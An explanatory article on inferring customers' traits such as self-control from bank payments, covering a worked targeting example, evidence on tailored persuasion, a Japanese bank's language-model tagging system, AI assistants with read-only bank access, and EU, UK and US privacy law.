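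Matz has since said, at an event at Columbia Business School, that it no longer takes eight research assistants to find out who people are and what they do, because the information already exists once someone picks up a phone or pays for coffee by card. According to the podcast Afford Anything, she discussed saving strategies suited to different personalities and the burden of managing one's own privacy in an interview linked to her 2025 book *Mindmasters*. PodRocket's *Why Nice People Struggle with Money*, a summary of the interview, describes her proposal for data cooperatives, member-owned organizations that let people benefit together from the information they share. A cooperative could bargain over terms that no single customer can negotiate, but it wouldn't by itself stop a bank from analysing its own records.

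### A million customers

Suppose a bank with a million customers flags the 100,000 with the lowest predicted self-control. The 2019 model's estimates of self-control had a correlation of about 0.27 with the questionnaire scores. If the estimates and scores both follow a bell curve, the flagged customers would compare with a random 100,000 as follows:

| Self-control score | Flagged by the model | Picked at random |
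|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Below the median, but not in the lowest tenth | 49,000 | 40,000 |
| Above the median | 31,000 | 50,000 |

The model finds twice as many people from the lowest tenth as random selection would, but four out of five customers it flags are not in that group. It also misses 80,000 people in the lowest tenth.

This may still be good enough for an advertiser. Suppose, using invented figures, that a casino pays £1 to send each letter and earns £600 from each new customer. Five in 1,000 people from the lowest tenth sign up, compared with one in 1,000 of everyone else. Writing to 100,000 random people brings in 140 customers and loses £16,000. Writing to 100,000 flagged people brings in 180 and makes £8,000. The casino doesn't need to know which individuals the model got wrong, because each mistake costs it only £1. The number of new gamblers from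 the lowest tenth doubles from 50 to 100.

When a lender uses these estimates to decide about individuals, gains from other decisions don't compensate a person it wrongly refuses. If it refused credit to everyone flagged as having low self-control, it would turn away 31,000 people with above-median self-control while accepting most of the people it meant to refuse. Even a correct estimate would only match the person's answer to one question about resisting temptation, which doesn't establish whether they would repay a loan.

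The same reasoning applies to protecting customers. A bank could offer everyone in the flagged group a voluntary block on gambling payments, since an unnecessary offer does little harm, but imposing the block would be much harder to justify.

The example probably overstates how accurately the bank could infer traits, because a model trained on users of a budgeting app might do worse on a bank's customers. To train its own model, the bank would first need questionnaire answers from a few thousand customers.

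### Whether matched messages persuade

An advertiser can also use a trait estimate to choose what to say. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski, Nave and Stillwell, 2017) is the best-known evidence that this works. The Facebook advertisements in that study reached more than 3.5 million people. Those matched to people's extraversion or openness got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ones.

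These figures are less reliable than the size of the study suggests. In a 2018 reply, Eckles, Gordon and Johnson pointed out that Facebook's software decides which users see each advertisement. The people who saw matched and mismatched versions may therefore have differed in ways unrelated to the match.

Later studies suggest that matching a message to a person's traits probably helps somewhat, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than untailored ones. In *Leveraging psychological fit to encourage saving behavior* (2023), Matz, Gladstone and Farrokhnia reported that messages suited to people's personalities helped low-income Americans to save. But in *The levers of political persuasion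 with conversational AI* (2025), which involved nearly 77,000 people in the UK, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalizing the arguments mattered much less than how developers had trained and prompted the models. That study dealt with political opinions, so its findings may not apply to purchases.

Estimating the trait from spending would shrink the benefit further. Suppose an advertiser has one message for extraverts and another for introverts. Choosing at random would give 50% of people the right message, and perfect knowledge would give it to everyone. A model whose predictions have a correlation of 0.15 with the trait would give it to 55%, which is only a tenth of the possible gain over chance. For materialism, the trait the model predicts best, the gain would be about a fifth of what is possible.

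### Profiling customers at a Japanese bank

Banks can also profile customers for marketing without estimating personality. *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito, 2026) describes a system that a major Japanese bank uses on tens of millions of customers. The researchers work at CyberAgent, a Tokyo company with a large online advertising business. Before the bank adopted the system, its staff read individual customers' transactions and wrote short descriptions of them by hand.

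A language model could read each customer's history, but the bank would have to pay for tens of millions of readings and repeat them as new transactions came in. The researchers avoid this by having the model label payment patterns rather than people. In the bank's data, a pattern is the other party's name and the direction of the payment. The direction matters because someone who pays a music school is probably a pupil or a parent, while someone the school pays probably teaches there.

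The system identifies the business behind each name using a company database and web searches, and drops names that could belong to several businesses. The model then describes the sort of person who would have that payment pattern, and estimates what share of such people each description fits. For payments to a company that offers housekeeping, babysitting and care for the elderly, the top description was a busy parent in a two-income household, with an estimated share of about 0.45. For payments from the company, the top description was an employee, at about 0.50.

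Finally, the system groups similar descriptions into tags, about 149 at first. Examples include parents who invest in education, people with a health-conscious lifestyle, and people planning an inheritance after retirement. Each customer gets the tags for the patterns in their records, and marketing staff can search for customers who fit a description. This takes only about 50,000 patterns, which reduces the number of items the model has to label by a factor of about 600.

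These tags describe roles, lifestyles and life events rather than Big Five scores, and the bank's customers did not fill in a questionnaire. The tags are also quite crude, because everyone who pays the same company gets the same tags from that payment. The model estimates that "busy parent" fits fewer than half of the people who pay the household-services company. Customers average about five transactions in six months, compared with about 75 a month in the British study, so a single payment can account for much of a customer's profile.

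Mitsuhashi and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the bank's data. They tested the method on public data instead, using the Amazon purchases of about 5,000 Americans who had also answered a survey. Across ten yes-or-no facts about these people, the average AUC was 61%, where guessing gives 50%. The AUC was 78% for having become pregnant and 74% for having had a child, but only 53% for smoking cigarettes and 52% for losing a job, which was indistinguishable from guessing.

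A language model that read each person's full purchase history also averaged 61%, so reducing the history to tags lost little information on average, but that doesn't make the tags accurate. The pregnancy result is also less impressive than it looks, because some of the evidence could have been baby products that people bought after the birth. The survey asked about events in 2021, but the purchases ran into 2022 and the system ignored their dates.

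The Amazon results also do not show how well the system works at the bank, because Amazon's records list the product, such as a children's picture book, whereas a bank usually sees only who received the money.

The researchers acknowledge that inferring facts about people from their purchases resembles an attack on their privacy. They left sexual orientation out of the list of attributes. The system runs on the bank's computers, so individual transactions never leave the bank. For consent to personalized marketing, the researchers rely on existing customer agreements. They also warn that targeting people by tag could unfairly affect who sees offers of housing or jobs, but they say whoever sets the targeting policy is responsible.

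Leaving out one attribute gives only limited protection, because the model also writes descriptions in its own words. In the Amazon test, it inferred from a self-help workbook that the buyer had recently begun therapy or a similar "mental health" journey, and it gave this inference an estimate of 0.45. The bank's tags also cover medical care.

### AI assistants with access to bank accounts

People can now also give AI assistants access to their financial records. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) announced such a feature for some US subscribers in May. With a user's permission, ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not full account numbers. It cannot move money, pay bills or make trades. According to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, the feature is now open to free users in the US too. They can separately connect their credit reports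 from Experian, a credit bureau.

Anthropic began offering a similar feature to paying US subscribers in November. Claude can see balances, credit limits, account details and up to two years of transactions, according to Keverenge's *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (2026). It cannot move money or see investment holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026). Another assistant, Instinct, gained read-only access to US users' accounts later that month, according to PYMNTS's *Plaid Powers Instinct AI Assistant’s Ability to Have Personalized Financial Conversations* (2026). All three connect to banks through Plaid, a company that passes account data to apps with the customer's permission.

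### What the law allows

The EU, the UK and the US all allow companies to profile people from their payments, but under different conditions.

Estimating a customer's self-control from payments is profiling under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates things such as a person's preferences, reliability or behaviour. A bank needs a legal basis for it, such as the customer's consent or a legitimate interest that the customer's interests don't override. The bank also can't reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one unless the customer consents or a law permits it. Customers can object to profiling for direct marketing at any time, and the bank must then stop.

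The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive data, including data that reveal health, religion or political opinions. Personality traits are not on the list, but a payment to a clinic or a church can reveal a person's health or religion. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Most advertising does not have such serious effects, but according to EU guidelines from 2018, it can if it exploits a known vulnerability, for example by repeatedly showing high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty.

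The EU's AI Act addresses the researchers' warning more directly. It bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour in seriously harmful ways by exploiting their age, disability or social or economic situation. Low self-control is not on that list, so the ban may not cover a gambling campaign aimed at people with that trait.

Budgeting apps face a tighter rule than banks, whose use of their own records falls under the GDPR's more flexible test. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, an app that reads a customer's accounts may use the data only for the service the customer explicitly requested. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, any other use, such as selling advertising based on customers' payments, requires the customer's consent or a law that provides for it.

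British law is similar in most of these respects. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 limit account-reading apps to the service the customer requested, and people can object to profiling for direct marketing. The main difference is that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives companies more freedom to make important decisions by computer alone, provided they tell people about the decision and let them contest it and ask for a human to step in. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

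The US has no general federal privacy law. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires a bank to let customers opt out before it shares their personal financial information with unaffiliated companies, except in certain cases, such as joint marketing with another financial institution. The act doesn't stop a bank from profiling its own customers to advertise to them. California's privacy law is stricter in general, but it exempts data that the federal act covers.

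In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports on a person's "character" and "personal characteristics" when a company supplies them for decisions on credit, insurance or employment. A firm that sold personality profiles to lenders could therefore have the same duties as a credit bureau, including letting people see and dispute their files.

The US came close to adopting a limit like Europe's for apps that read bank accounts. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would stop an app from targeting ads with data it obtained for another service. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule while the bureau reconsidered it.
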